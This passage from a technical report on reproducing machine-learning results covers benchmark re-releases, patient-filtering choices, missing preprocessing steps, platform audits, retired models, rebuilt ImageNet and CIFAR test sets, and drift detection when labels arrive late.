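The relative improvement was much easier to reproduce, at least on the two latest snapshots. For June 2023, the figures in the table imply that BM25 scored about 0.16 on the old release and 0.25 on the new one. Boosting's lead over BM25 grew from about 0.11 to 0.17, which gives the effect ratio of 1.57, but on both releases the lead was about 68% of BM25's score. The June results are what we would expect if the new release had raised every score by 57%.

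On the three earlier snapshots, relative improvement was 31 to 54 percentage points larger in the re-run. Fresher labels may be part of the reason. The old release had only six snapshots (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, *Counterfactual Query Rewriting to Use Historical Relevance Feedback*, 2025), whereas the new one has one for every month. For January 2023, the most recent earlier labels came from September in the old release and from December in the new one. But fresher labels can't explain the change for July 2022, because both releases had a snapshot for June.

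The broader conclusions mostly survived. Both methods still beat BM25 on every snapshot, and boosting still beat relevance feedback on four of the five.

### Separating changes in the data from changes in the code

Keller and colleagues think the differences between the releases are the most likely cause, although they also mention improvements to the methods. The unified IDs could well have helped boosting, which relies on identifying pages that have appeared before. However, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the data because the code also changed. For example, the original relevance feedback method chose its extra words using a separate database of page texts, while the new version used the previous snapshot's search index, which the researchers consider better in theory.

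BM25's scores suggest that the data had a large effect, since BM25 doesn't use earlier labels and was not one of the rewritten methods. It scored 0.134 for August 2023 in Keller and colleagues' earlier paper on the old release, and 0.254 in the 2025 competition. This comparison is approximate because the earlier paper included only queries that had occurred in a previous snapshot.

Differences in implementation can also change the score. In the 2025 competition, another team's version of boosting scored 0.374 for August 2023, compared with 0.338 in the re-run. The two versions may have used different settings or a different number of earlier snapshots.

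Running both versions of the code on both releases would answer the question. The table gives an example for boosting in August 2023. The two scores marked with an asterisk are invented.

| | 2024 release | 2025 release |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 code | 0.199 | 0.325* |
| 2025 code | 0.205* | 0.338 |

With these figures, changing the data first adds 0.126, and then changing the code adds 0.013. Changing the code first adds 0.006, and then changing the data adds 0.133. Either way, the data account for more than 90% of the 0.139 increase. If the two orders gave very different answers, the new code's gain would depend on something found only in the new data, such as unified IDs. The researchers should then report the results for both orders rather than a single percentage.

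The method is the same as at the Michigan hospital, where researchers re-extracted a year's records through the old pipeline, except that here the code changes instead of the year. It would also take fairly little work. The new software can load a dataset from disk if it has the right format, so one of the missing runs would mainly require converting the old release. The other would require adapting the old code to read the new files without changing anything else.

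A further test could separate the effects of the data changes. Scoring only the queries that appear in both releases would remove the effect of the added queries. Restoring the old page IDs in the new release would then show how much the unified IDs contributed, if the organisers had kept a list linking the old IDs to the new ones.

### Studies that keep different patients

Two studies can use the same database and still test their models on different cases. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tried to rebuild the patient groups from 28 published studies that predicted deaths using MIMIC, the Boston intensive-care database. Their groups often had a different number of patients than the studies had reported. Researchers make many choices about whom to include, which variables to use and how to clean them, and a different choice at any step can change the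 score. Johnson and colleagues therefore call for clearer reporting of these choices, open code and public benchmarks.

A single rule about which patients to include can change a model's reported accuracy. In an invented example, a model is correct for 90% of patients with complete records and 70% of patients whose records have gaps. If a fifth of all patients have gaps, its overall accuracy is 86%. A study that excludes those patients will report 90% for the same model.

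Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested eleven common filters, mostly on MIMIC-III. They trained random forests on seven vital signs from the first 24 hours of a patient's stay to predict death in hospital and, as a separate task, whether the patient would spend more than three days in intensive care. They applied each filter separately and compared the results with those from unfiltered data.

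Some filters removed only obvious errors. The highest heart rate in the raw data was 9,999,999 beats per minute. Deleting impossible values removed 507 of about 1.16 million heart-rate records and reduced the standard deviation from 9,292 to 24, while the median stayed at 86.

Other filters removed whole patients. One removed anyone with at least 10% of their hourly readings missing or zero. Gaps often occur when staff disconnect a patient from the monitors for a scan or an operation, so this filter changes which kinds of patients stay in the study. After the researchers applied it, average heart rate and blood pressure rose among the patients who died and fell among those who survived.

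The study is less clear about whether removing patients makes the task easier. Subedar and colleagues write in one passage that filters of this kind made deaths harder to predict, but in another that the 10% filter improved macro-F1. They also found that the same filter could help with one task and hurt the other. A difference between two published scores may therefore come from the filters rather than the models, but it is hard to predict whether a filter will raise or lower a score.

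To detect a filter that has changed the task, the researchers recommend McNemar's test, which considers only the patients that one model classifies correctly and the other doesn't. If b patients are right only with the filter and c only without it, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

They treat a p-value below 0.0001 as a sign that the filter has fundamentally changed the problem. With a large dataset, this rule also flags trivial changes. Suppose b is 300 and c is 200 among 46,000 patients, about as many as in MIMIC-III. The statistic is 20 and the p-value is about 0.00001, although accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points. It is more informative to list the patients that a filter removes, compare their outcomes with everyone else's, and report the model's score on them separately.

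### Missing preprocessing steps

People repeating a study may prepare the data differently even when the original code is public. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (Duan, 2025) reviewed seven papers about detecting AI-generated images. For four of them, researchers who repeated the work had obtained different results. Discussions with the original authors explained or fixed the problem in three cases but not the fourth. In one of the three, the original team had released all its code, but those repeating the study had used different settings and preprocessing. Restoring the original steps brought the results much closer to the published ones.

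Duan's experiments help explain why such steps matter. Many image generators use a component called a VAE to turn an internal representation into pixels, and it leaves faint patterns in the fine detail of the image. Duan trained a detector to tell photographs from copies that had passed through a VAE. He trained a second detector the same way, except that he first saved the photographs, but not the copies, as compressed JPEG files. The table shows the share of images each detector classified correctly.

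| Detector's training data | Photographs | Photographs, as JPEG | Generated images | Generated images, as JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG compression | 92.1% | 97.5% | 99.3% | 3.2% |
| Photographs compressed | 26.6% | 83.1% | 100% | 21% |

The first detector detected almost every generated image, but almost none after JPEG compression, which had destroyed the patterns it relied on. The second had apparently learned to treat compression as a sign of a real photograph, so it classified most uncompressed photographs as fake. This is the same kind of shortcut as those in the malware datasets. If a benchmark's makers saved its images as JPEGs to reduce the file size, a detector like the first could go from detecting almost every generated image to missing almost all of them, even though the images would look the same to a person.

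These results come from one type of detector and a small test set. They show that a single missing step can make a reproduction fail, but not how often that happens.

### A platform that has changed

A study of a live service has no fixed test set to reuse. In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated experiments on how TikTok chooses videos, more than three years after one of the original studies (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). Automated accounts watched videos and sometimes liked them or followed their creators. The researchers then compared TikTok's recommendations to these accounts with its recommendations to control accounts. The work took about nine person-months.

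Some of the difficulties came from the original studies. One study's code had no description of its database, and the link to another's code no longer worked. Important details were also missing, such as how long an account should watch each video. Without the videos that the original accounts received, nobody can tell whether TikTok's algorithm has changed or only the videos on the platform have.

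TikTok had also changed. About a quarter of the items were now advertisements and one in 20 was a livestream, both far more than before. Accounts in one original study had shown an interest in a sports event that was long over, so Mosnar and colleagues had to choose new interests. TikTok also banned five of their accounts during the study and another 15 afterwards.

The main finding also changed. In the original studies, following a creator had the strongest effect on recommendations, but in 2025 watching a video did. The algorithm may have changed, or a fault in TikTok's website may have produced the new result. When the researchers requested their accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing, and the same was true of ordinary accounts that used the website instead of the app. The recommendation system may therefore never have received those actions.

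Another result depended heavily on the measure. Mosnar and colleagues compared the hashtags of videos using the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. By this measure, the videos shown to accounts in different countries were about a tenth as similar as those shown to control accounts in the United States. When the researchers instead counted two videos as similar if any hashtag matched, similarity was about 65% for accounts in different countries and 80–90% for the control accounts. Someone repeating the audit with a different measure could easily have concluded that the effect of location had changed.

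### Models that are no longer available

Companies can also withdraw a model that researchers have evaluated. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eight language models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, and measured how well the lists from repeated runs agreed. The average Jaccard index ranged from 0.39 to 0.96. Within ten weeks, four of the eight models were no longer available from the provider.

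These were open models, so researchers with the right hardware may still be able to run some of them, which they couldn't do with a proprietary model. The results could differ if the provider used different software or settings.

A ninth model, from DeepSeek, had returned no usable answers during the study. Sarkar later suspected that the study's software had stopped waiting for its responses too soon. By then the provider had retired the model, so no one could check.

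Sarkar had saved many of the models' raw outputs, so he could still check some of the study's conclusions. Some prompts had been tested in more than one round, and there were two reasonable rules for choosing the round. Switching rules changed the results of four of the eight models and moved the overall result by seven percentage points. When Sarkar resampled the prompts, the worst model stayed last 99% of the time, but the best model stayed first only 68% of the time. Part of the original ranking was therefore unreliable even before any models disappeared.

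Two versions of a MiniMax model show why results should be compared on the same cases. One version had an average agreement between runs of 0.96 on three prompts, and the other had 0.70 on six. Both had perfect agreement on the two prompts that both completed, so the gap came entirely from prompts that only one of them had completed.

### Splitting a failed replication into parts

When a replication uses new participants, researchers can't compare its results with the original study's case by case. *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications* (Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler, 2023) presents a method for estimating how much of the discrepancy between the two results comes from differences in variables that both studies measured, and applies it to experiments in behavioural science.

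The method distinguishes covariates, which are characteristics that participants have before the experiment, from mediators, which are intermediate steps through which a treatment works. Let $\theta_{\text{orig}}$ and $\theta_{\text{rep}}$ be the treatment's effects in the original and replication populations. The researchers give some replication participants more weight than others so that the covariates match those in the original study, and call the resulting effect $\theta_X$. They then match the mediators as well, which gives $\theta_{XM}$. The difference between the two populations splits into three parts:

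$$\theta_{\text{orig}}-\theta_{\text{rep}}=\underbrace{(\theta_X-\theta_{\text{rep}})}_{\text{covariates}}+\underbrace{(\theta_{XM}-\theta_X)}_{\text{mediation}}+\underbrace{(\theta_{\text{orig}}-\theta_{XM})}_{\text{residual}}$$

A fourth part comes from chance differences between the published effects. It includes publication bias, journals' tendency to prefer significant results, which makes original effects look too large.

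In one example, Jin and colleagues simulate a programme that encourages students to do extra reading. Reading raises a student's test score by 2 × (22 − age) points, or six points at age 19 and two at age 21. In the original study, the average age is 19 and the programme raises the share of students who read by 50 percentage points, so its effect is 6 × 0.5 = 3 points. In the replication, the average age is 21 and the share rises by 25 percentage points, so the effect is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 points.

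Matching the students' ages raises the replication's effect to 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 points, and matching the amount of reading as well raises it to 3 points. Age therefore explains 1.0 point of the 2.5-point gap, and the weaker programme explains the remaining 1.5. A new replication with younger students and a better-run programme should find the original effect.

The real replications were harder to explain. In one original experiment, Dutch students watched a video of a car crash and then thought about it while following a moving dot with their eyes. They correctly answered 1.14 fewer questions about the video than a control group. In a Californian replication, the difference was only 0.09. The replication team suggested that depression might be the reason, since over 13% of its participants had moderate or severe scores and none of the Dutch students did. But matching the two groups on depression,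 age, sex and other measures hardly reduced the gap, which remained large and statistically significant. A simple difference between the countries is also an unlikely explanation, because another replication in the Netherlands found little or no effect.

In a second case, American students who had watched a comedy clip valued future payments about $3 more highly than a control group, but British students valued them six cents less. The replication team thought the clip hadn't cheered up the British students. Matching the students' reported moods didn't reduce the gap, and chance and publication bias could explain all of it.

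In the third case, the test items changed. An experiment had found that asking people to judge the accuracy of one headline made them better at choosing which COVID-19 headlines to share. The replication used 30 new headlines because the old ones were out of date, and the effect fell from 0.034 to 0.015. Chance could explain this difference too, and matching the participants explained almost none of it. When Jin and colleagues analysed true and false headlines separately, matching roughly halved both gaps, but neither change was statistically significant, and the two cancelled out in the combined result.

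The residual is often large because it contains everything the studies didn't measure, such as small differences in procedure. The characteristics that researchers usually record, such as age and sex, may differ between two studies but have little influence on the treatment's effect. Matching can even widen the gap. In another simulated example, the reading programme works best for students who have taken calculus, which neither study recorded. Younger students in the replication are less likely to have taken it, so matching the original study's ages makes the two groups differ more in the share of students who have taken calculus.

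*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) reached a similar conclusion in a larger analysis, which covered 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated the same experiments. Adjusting for covariates wasn't enough to predict the results at another site reliably. However, the unexplained shift was often no larger than the measured shift when both were put on a standard scale. A large measured shift between two sites is therefore a warning that the unexplained shift may also be large. The researchers don't expect this to hold when a study deliberately recruits a different kind of participant, and it may not hold for a benchmark that its makers have deliberately reprocessed.

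The same method could help explain the LongEval result, with boosting as the treatment and BM25 as the control. The covariates could include query length, and the mediator could be the number of pages that boosting moved in the ranking. If unified IDs helped boosting recognise more pages, the effect would appear as mediation. A change in how the organisers calculated relevance labels would be part of the residual.

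### What to check first and what to archive

When a reproduction gives a different score, it makes sense to start with the cheapest checks and those that can rule out the most causes:

1. Calculate the published score again from the original predictions, if they are available. This tests the metric and the labels without running a model.
2. Run the original code on the original data several times. If the scores don't include the published one, the new data can't be the only cause.
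3. Compare the two versions of the data, including the number of cases, the frequency of each outcome, the missing values and the IDs. Look at some of the cases that appear in only one version.
4. Run a simple baseline, such as BM25, on both versions. A large change in its score means that the test has become easier or harder.
5. Compare scores on the cases that both versions share.
6. Run the old and new code on the old and new data, then restore individual preprocessing steps one at a time.
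7. Use matching to estimate how much of the remaining difference comes from measured characteristics.

Researchers can reasonably conclude that the world has changed or that the original finding was wrong only after these checks. If a model or platform is no longer available, the second and sixth checks may be impossible, and the answer will depend on what the original researchers saved.

Vollmer, Mateen and colleagues (2018), in *Machine learning and AI research for Patient Benefit*, recommend making the preprocessing code available along with the methods, settings and random seeds. Sarkar adds the date of measurement, the raw output of every run and a record of which round of testing each result came from. Dated snapshots of the data, the fixed model and every version of its code are as useful here as they are for a deployed model. The failures described above suggest saving a few more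 things:

- The evaluation data both before and after preprocessing, with a hash for each file.
- A list of the cases the study excluded and the rule that excluded each one.
- The score for every case, for the baseline as well as the new method. An average alone can't be recalculated for the cases that two releases share.
- For a live service, everything it showed to each account, with the time and the account's recorded actions.

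Researchers who cannot publish their data for privacy or copyright reasons can still publish the case IDs, hashes and extraction code, so that anyone with permission to use the data can check whether they have the same cases. Organisations that maintain a benchmark should keep old releases available and publish a list that links old IDs to new ones. They should also run a few standard methods on the old and new releases, so that later researchers know how much of a change in score to expect from the data alone.

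## Rebuilding a test set to check an old score

LongEval's organisers reprocessed data they already had. Researchers can also check an old score by replication, collecting new test data with the original procedure. Developers have never seen the new examples, so the test can show whether years of work on a benchmark produced better models or only models that do well on one test set.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. On ImageNet, the best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. Later work traced most of the ImageNet drop to how the team had selected the new images.

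### Following the original recipes

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 small images of ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks. Its makers took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million images that search engines had returned for various keywords, and paid students to pick out the suitable ones. Recht and colleagues went back to Tiny Images to build a new test set. They matched each keyword's share of the images in CIFAR-10, because images of the same kind of object can differ by keyword. A "stealth bomber", for example, looks quite unlike other aeroplanes. One researcher did the students' job and chose about 9,000 candidates. Another reviewed them, and the team removed near-copies of images already in CIFAR-10. The new test set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images. The team first reported results on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018).

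ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and most papers report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images, nearly all of which came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Recht and colleagues searched Flickr for photographs from July 2012 to July 2013, the year after ImageNet's last release. They avoided the original period because ImageNet's makers might already have used its best images. They extended the search to July 2014 for categories with too few good images.

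Many search results show the wrong thing or are unclear, so ImageNet's makers had paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select the images that showed the right object. Recht and colleagues did the same, with at least ten workers for each image. They mixed some original ImageNet images into the tasks and measured the selection frequency of every image, which is the share of workers who selected it. They then chose new images whose frequencies had a similar spread to those of the originals. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images had a frequency between 60% and 80%, they chose four of the ten new goldfish images from that range. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images with an average selection frequency of 73%, compared with 71% for the originals.

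The table shows some of the 34 models that the team tested on CIFAR-10 and the 67 it tested on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
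| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

Every model did worse on the new images. The drops are too large to be due to chance, since the 95% margin of error for 10,000 images is at most one percentage point.

### Was repeated tuning the cause?

The obvious suspect was repeated tuning. Researchers had spent years keeping the changes that raised their scores on the same test images, and some of those changes may have helped only on those images. Let $\hat R_{\text{old}}$ and $\hat R_{\text{new}}$ be a model's error rates on the two test sets, and $R_{\text{old}}$ and $R_{\text{new}}$ its expected error rates on the distributions behind them. Then

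$$\hat R_{\text{new}}-\hat R_{\text{old}}=\underbrace{(R_{\text{old}}-\hat R_{\text{old}})}_{\text{tuning}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{old}})}_{\text{different images}}+\underbrace{(\hat R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{new}})}_{\text{chance}}.$$

One model's scores aren't enough to separate the first two parts, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. Later models had gone through more rounds of tuning, so if tuning were the main cause, they should have lost the most accuracy, and some older models should have overtaken them. But no model moved more than four places in the rankings on CIFAR-10 or five on ImageNet, and the later models generally lost fewer points. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

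Other checks on CIFAR-10 also failed to explain the drop. Choosing new training settings to suit the new test set raised one model's accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%. About 8% of the old test images had near-copies in the training set, but for a typical model these inflated the old score by less than a point. The new images weren't noticeably harder for people. Nine graduate students labelled the images in each test set that were hardest for models, and on average they did slightly better on the new ones.

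Recht and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't rule out every effect of tuning. If tuning had inflated every model's old score by the same amount, the ranking would be the same.

The team thought the choice of images was a more likely cause. From the same Flickr candidates, they built two more ImageNet test sets with higher average selection frequencies. On ImageNetV2, where the average frequency was 73%, average accuracy was 11.8 points below the old score. It was 3.2 points below on the second set (85%) and 2.1 points above on the third (93%). The team had checked the labels in all three sets, so the choice of which correctly labelled images to keep could change accuracy by about 14 points.

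### How noisy measurements selected harder images

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that ImageNetV2's selection frequencies did not really match the originals. The frequencies were supposed to match so that they would not cause a drop in accuracy. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select an image, so some unclear images get a high score by luck. This happened more often with the Flickr candidates because many of them were unclear images, whereas ImageNet's makers had already removed most of theirs.

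Suppose, with invented figures, that workers select a clear image 90% of the time and an unclear one 50% of the time, and that 8,000 of 10,000 ImageNet images are clear but only 2,000 of 10,000 Flickr candidates are. Ten workers judge each image, and the researchers match images that exactly eight workers selected. A clear image has a 19.4% chance of getting eight votes, and an unclear one has a 4.4% chance.

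| Source | Clear images with eight votes | Unclear images with eight votes | Share that are clear | Average true selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,550 | 88 | 95% | 88% |
| Flickr candidates | 387 | 352 | 52% | 71% |

All these images have a measured frequency of 80%, but the Flickr images are much less clear on average. If a model classifies 80% of clear images and 50% of unclear ones correctly, it will score 78% on the matched ImageNet images and 66% on the Flickr ones. The problem doesn't show in the original votes, which are the same for both groups, but it would show if new workers voted, because they would select the Flickr images less often.

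More workers reduce the bias. Engstrom and colleagues show this with a simple model in which the true frequencies of the Flickr candidates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and those of ImageNet follow Beta(α + 1, β). With n workers per image, the distribution of true frequencies in the matched test set is

$$p_{\text{matched}}=\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}.$$

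If α and β are both 2, matching with ten workers gives a test set that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like the unfiltered Flickr pool. With 40 workers, the Flickr share falls to 9%.

To measure the real bias, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image, with old and new images mixed together. The workers selected the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Both figures were higher than in the first study, perhaps because Engstrom and colleagues hired only workers with good records. The bias also appeared in Recht and colleagues' own data, which helps answer any doubts raised by this difference between the studies. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

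They then estimated how accurate the models would have been if the true selection frequencies had matched.

| Correction | Remaining drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 points |
| Reweight the new images using 40 workers' votes | 5.7 points |
| Also estimate the remaining bias by leaving out one worker at a time | 4.6 points |
| Model the true frequencies directly | 3.6 points (± 1.5) |

By the last estimate, the bias explains about 8 of the 11.7 points. That estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of the true distributions, although the result changed little when the researchers made the model more or less flexible. The first correction understates the effect because even 40 votes are noisy.

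Several things could explain the remaining 3.6 points. Some workers select more images than others regardless of what they are shown, which adds noise that the correction doesn't account for. Both ImageNet's original workers and a later group had approved the old images, while only the later group had approved the new ones. Tuning and other differences between the images may also have contributed, but the data aren't sufficient to separate these causes.

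The models did misclassify as many ImageNetV2 images as reported, but the images were harder than Recht and colleagues had intended. The correction doesn't explain the drop on CIFAR-10.1, because the researchers chose those images themselves and didn't match selection frequencies.

### Predicting a new score from an old one

The old and new accuracies follow a line so closely that one can predict the other. Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNet, in percentages, is

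$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2.$$

ResNet-152 had an old accuracy of 78.3%, so the line predicts 66.7%. Its measured accuracy was 67.0%.

A straight line works poorly over a wide range. The weakest model, which used a method from before neural networks became standard, scored 21.2% on the old test. The line predicts 3.3% on the new one, but the model scored 15.0%. The fit is better after a probit transform, written $\Phi^{-1}$. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and the probit of an accuracy is the z at which $\Phi(z)$ equals that accuracy. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The line is then

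$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy})=a\cdot\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})+b.$$

The line through just two of the networks in the earlier table, AlexNet and PNASNet, has a slope a of about 0.94 and an offset b of about −0.305. The probit of ResNet-152's old accuracy is 0.782, so the line predicts a new probit of 0.94 × 0.782 − 0.305 = 0.430, which converts back to an accuracy of 66.6%. For the weakest model, the same line predicts 14.5%, close to the measured 15.0%.

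The transform also changes the evidence about tuning. On the probit scale, PNASNet lost slightly more than the much older AlexNet, so the finding that later models lose less depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. But if PNASNet had lost only as much as AlexNet on this scale, it would have scored about 74% instead of 72%, so an increase in tuning between the two models could explain only about 1.5 points of its 10.7-point drop.

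Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely the linear pattern holds, using more than 3,000 trained models. R², the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for, was 0.995 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.996 for ImageNetV2. The pattern also held outside rebuilt tests. When models trained on satellite images from 2002–2013 classified images from 2016–2018, R² was 0.984. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely away from it.

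Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty τ, each model has a skill s, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy on the whole test set is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

The probit of accuracy therefore rises linearly with skill on both test sets, so plotting one probit against the other also gives a straight line. Harder images lower the line without changing the order of the models. This explanation assumes that the same images are hard for every model, which is plausible for networks trained on the same data but less so for models that rely on different features.

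### Where the line fails

The tissue slides in the WILDS benchmark are a clear exception. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on slides from hospitals seen in training scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital, so the old score would be almost useless for choosing a model there.

How well a line fits also depends on the kind of change. When the researchers added independent random noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. Their mathematical model predicts this difference, but it is much simpler than real images. They don't claim to know in general which changes will produce a line.

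Models trained on other data may follow a different line. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 without training them on it. The models' accuracy fell on another rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, but by less than the accuracy of models trained on CIFAR-10. This suggests that part of the usual drop comes from features that suit the original dataset and part from harder images. On the camera-trap photographs, networks first trained on ImageNet also followed a different line from networks trained only on the photographs.

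*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that when training data contain both wrong labels and irrelevant features, models that are more accurate on the old distribution can be less accurate on the new one.

A more serious objection is that a rebuilt test set can contain the same spurious cues as the original. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass behind them, the same kind of shortcut as the backgrounds in the camera-trap photographs. If 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels on sand, a model that uses only the background will be 95% accurate and will score higher than a model that recognises the animals' shapes with 90% accuracy. Rebuilding the test set with the same recipe will probably reproduce the same backgrounds, and the background model will score higher again. If the backgrounds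 were unrelated to the animals, the background model's accuracy would fall to 50%.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to benchmarks meant to test models under distribution shift. If the new data reversed a spurious cue, relying on that cue would raise a model's accuracy on the old data and lower it on the new data. So if models that are more accurate on the old data are reliably more accurate on the new data too, the benchmark probably contains no such harmful change. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that many popular benchmarks therefore fail to test the problem they were designed for.

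*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that harmful cues are not rare in practice. A search of standard benchmarks found groups of images on which models with higher accuracy on the old test set had lower accuracy on the new one. A few of these groups each made up more than half of the new test set. A search like this can turn up some groups by chance, so the most convincing check is whether the pattern also holds for models not used in the search. The images in each group shared recognisable features, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

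*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) notes that published results from benchmarks designed around spurious cues often disagree. It proposes three requirements for such a benchmark: models trained in the ordinary way should do badly on it, it should separate good remedies from poor ones, and its results should agree with those of similar benchmarks.

### What a rebuilt test can establish

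A rebuilt test can show whether an old ranking holds on examples that developers have never seen. It is most informative about models whose old scores differed clearly. Six CIFAR-10 networks with old accuracies between 93.0% and 93.6% had new accuracies between 84.2% and 86.5%, and their order changed. Each new score has a margin of error of more than a point, so the test isn't precise enough to show which network is best.

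The old and new scores may both be correct for their own images, so a lower score on the new test doesn't prove that the old one was wrong. The new score also doesn't show how a model will perform on customers' phone photographs, for example, which differ from Flickr images in ways the recipe never varied. The line can help predict this only if someone has labelled enough phone photographs to test several models on them, so it doesn't replace methods that estimate performance without labels.

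Researchers rebuilding a test set can avoid some of the uncertainty by using one group of workers to choose the images and another to check that the selection frequencies match. Engstrom and colleagues tried this with the original ImageNetV2 votes, using five workers per image for the matching and the rest for the check. The first group's votes overstated the selection frequency of the chosen images by two to three percentage points.

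Separating the effect of tuning from the effect of different images takes more planning. Recht and colleagues recommend that the makers of a benchmark collect extra test data at the start, split them at random and keep one part hidden for several years. Both parts then come from the same distribution, so if models do worse on the hidden part by more than chance would explain, tuning is the likely cause. The hidden images also have to stay off the web. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that newer models train on such large web collections that a test set meant to be unfamiliar may resemble data they have already seen.

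## Estimating performance when the true answers are not yet known

Rebuilding a test set requires new labels, and in many uses of machine learning the labels arrive long after the predictions. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when a customer disputes it, and a borrower may take months or years to default. In the music-streaming case that Leest and colleagues studied, the model predicts whether a customer will leave seven days before their subscription expires, and the customer counts as lost if they haven't renewed within 30 days after it expires. The company has to wait 37 days to check a prediction, so a model that starts failing today could make bad predictions for more than a month before anyone finds out.

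Until the true answers arrive, the team has its old labelled data, the new inputs and the model's predictions. It can't forecast a sudden change in performance from earlier scores, and it can predict new accuracy from old accuracy only if other models have already been tested on the new data. Several other methods need no new labels, but each relies on an assumption about what has changed.

### Tests for changes in the data

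Monitoring software usually looks for changes in the inputs, known as drift. The standard tool is a two-sample test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the old and new data. For a numerical input such as the size of a payment, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

$$D=\max_z\,\big|F_{\text{old}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)\big|,$$

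where F(z) is the share of cases with a value of at most z. Suppose 30% of old payments and 45% of new ones are for £10 or less, and the gap is smaller at every other amount. D is then 0.15. With 500 payments in each sample, chance would produce a gap above 0.086 only about 5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm.

A team that tests 20 inputs has 20 chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by 20, which raises the gap needed for an alarm to about 0.116. For inputs that are categories, such as the type of card, a chi-squared test compares the number of cases in each category with the number expected if nothing had changed.

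Testing inputs one at a time misses changes in how they combine. A domain classifier, a model trained to tell old data from new, can detect these changes. The team labels every old case 0 and every new case 1, trains the classifier on half of the data and tests it on the other half. With equal numbers of old and new cases, a classifier that is right about half the time has found no difference. Uka and colleagues used this method to show how much their cattle data had changed in a year.

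*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared such tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, which the researchers altered by adding noise or removing images of one class, among other changes. Running the two-sample tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier, instead of on the raw images, worked best.

### Why an alarm is weak evidence that the model is worse

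A test can detect a change in the data that barely affects the model's error rate. In the earlier streaming example, the model is wrong about 40% of inactive customers and 5% of active ones. If the inactive share rises from 10% to 10.3%, the change is statistically significant in two samples of 100,000 customers each, but the error rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking data, describes a test that partly addresses this problem by treating every batch as if it had at most 75 cases. This limit is meant to keep large batches from triggering alarms over trivial differences.

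An alarm also can't show whether the model has become worse or better. A model can become much worse without triggering an alarm, as happened when a rival courted the streaming service's active customers.

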